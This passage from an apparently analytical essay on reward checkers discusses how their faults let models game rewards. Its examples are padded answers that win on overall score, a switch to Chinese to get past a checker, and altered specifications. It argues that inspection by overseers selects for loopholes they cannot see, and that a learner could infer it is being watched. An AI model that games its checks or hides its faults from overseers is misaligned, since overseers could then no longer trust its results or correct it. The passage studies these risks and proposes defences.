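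The model also padded its answers outside the training task. On real access policies it had never seen, it named nearly every relevant fact and many irrelevant ones. It got the highest overall score of any version on those policies because the scoring formula happened to favour naming everything. Overseers who looked only at the overall score would have picked the version that padded its answers.

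### What a fault says about its author

A checker's rewards are the same whether its author was careless, short of time or running an experiment, so a learner can't tell from the rewards alone why the checker has a fault. Moya, Thornley and Lin proved a similar result for overseers who want different things. A person who writes a checker that ignores needless facts was probably worried about explanations that leave something out, and didn't think about explanations that put too much in. A learner could infer this about its overseer, but in this experiment it would have been wrong, because the researchers built the fault in deliberately.

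A single fault therefore reveals little about its author, but a collection of faults may reveal more, because different authors make different mistakes. *Lean-GAP* (2026) compared the errors of AI models that translate mathematics into Lean. DeepSeek-R1 tended to fall back on statements whose conclusion was trivially true, while GPT-5 more often claimed that something exists without saying anything about it. Someone who saw many translations could probably guess which model had written them. There is little reason to think that human translators are more uniform.

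The direction of a checker's errors also reflects how it was made. Gupta and Joshi report that ordinary test suites tend to accept wrong programs. In one study they cite, 62% of an AI model's attempts to repair such tests were defective and rejected a known correct solution. Checkers that compare mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) explains that these checkers rely on large sets of hand-written rules about which expressions are equal, and that even careful rule writers miss some cases. In one audit Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same correct rewritings.

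A model trained with the strictest of these checkers would learn to write answers in the notation the checker's author had expected. In one experiment, a checker rejected correct answers in English, and the model began to answer in Chinese, an adjustment it could make without any theory about who might not want answers in English.

A learner would need several checkers by the same person, as in the proposed experiment, to learn about the author rather than a checker. Most automatic pipelines use one checker for each kind of problem, so a learner has a strong incentive to learn the checker and hardly any to learn about its author.

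### When overseers reject, patch and retrain

Human judgment can still affect training when a program calculates every reward, because overseers look at the results and decide what to do next. In Tan's Dafny study, for example, Tan read the outputs of the first run, then had Claude Opus 4.5 score a wider set of tasks for difficulty, for how well each specification matched its description, and for whether it gave away the answer. Filtering on these scores left 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. In the last run, altering the specification carried a penalty of 0.5 instead of earning nothing. No person graded programs during training, but the later models learned from tasks and penalties that reflected one person's view of what had gone wrong.

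This kind of selection favours faults that overseers don't notice. Suppose out of 100 trained versions of a model, 50 do the intended work, 25 exploit a loophole that overseers can see and 25 exploit one they can't. If the overseers reject every version that looks wrong, 75 are left. The share doing the intended work rises from 50% to 67%, so inspection helps. But the share exploiting the invisible loophole also rises, from 25% to 33%, and the overseers can't see any of the faults that remain.

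Kumar and Garrabrant thought this outer-loop pressure was comparatively weak because it acts less often. A system with a model of an inspector can test thousands of ideas against that model before producing anything, while inspectors reject a whole design only occasionally. Counting the bits of information conveyed supports this view. Choosing the best of 16 versions conveys at most 4 bits, so twenty rounds convey at most 80, while R1-Zero's grades could have carried 5.3 million.

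The count leaves out what overseers write when they patch the checks. A new test or a stricter rule can contain hundreds of bits about what its author noticed, and these reach the next learner through its rewards. A model trained from scratch after the patch has no evidence that anything changed, because the penalty for altering a specification is just another rule in its training. For a model that keeps training after the patch, a trick that used to pass now fails. If it can represent that change, it has evidence that something outside the task is reacting to what it does.

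Overseers can weaken this pressure by finding faults before training starts. Ray recommends testing a checker on large numbers of generated wrong answers and fixing the checker wherever it accepts one. Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each of their checkers preferred the worse of two explanations, which requires no trained model. When overseers find a fault this way, they repair it without choosing between models, so the repair can't favour a model whose faults they happened to miss. They should still inspect the trained model, and they probably will.

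### Ranking the pipelines

The table ranks six ways of producing rewards from least to most revealing about the overseers. No experiment has compared them, so the order is a judgment based on how each one works. It assumes that the learner has no information beyond its tasks and rewards, and that the overseers do the same amount of inspecting and patching in every case.

| Source of rewards | What the grader accepts | The people who set it up | People in general |
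|---|---|---|---|
| A board game with fixed rules | The rules | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| A physics simulator with generated tasks | Its approximations | What they left out of the physics | Almost nothing |
| A proof checker with translated theorems | Gaps between the formal statement and the intended one | Which problems interest them, and which conditions they forget | Very little |
| Hand-written tests and specifications | Cases that nobody tests, and how partial credit works | Which mistakes they expected | Some, if many authors share the same oversights |
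| An AI judge with a rubric | Padding, vagueness and other shortcuts | Their priorities, as the rubric expresses them | Human shortcuts that the judge has copied |
| Human raters | Whatever the raters let through | How much time they have, and where they disagree | How attention, fatigue and persuasion work |

The order isn't the same at every level. A physics simulator may have more exploitable faults than Lean's kernel, so it could teach a learner more about what its grader accepts. The simulator ranks lower because a program generates its tasks, while a collection of theorems reflects the interests of the people who assembled it. A careless set of hand-written tests could also reveal more than a well-designed AI judge.

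The pipelines that reveal the least also cover the fewest useful tasks. Tan notes that a team of expert mathematicians once took a month to translate the statement of one theorem into Lean, before they could start on the proof. Proofs about software are often three to ten times as long as the program. Developers therefore verify small critical components, such as cryptography and the cores of operating systems, but not most other software. Arunkumar and colleagues could calculate true quality only because their policies depended on ten facts with a few possible values each.

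Kumar and Garrabrant saw this drawback in their own proposal. Even if a system that knew nothing about people became extremely good at proving theorems or building things atom by atom, they found it unclear how anyone would use it to produce a good future. Someone would have to turn useful goals into precise tasks that don't depend on people. For their transit network, an automatic checker would need a formula that specifies how much a shorter wait is worth compared with a lower fare, and how far an elderly passenger can walk to a stop. A learner could find out a good deal about people from that formula, as it could from the passenger figures in the design brief, even if no rater saw the designs.
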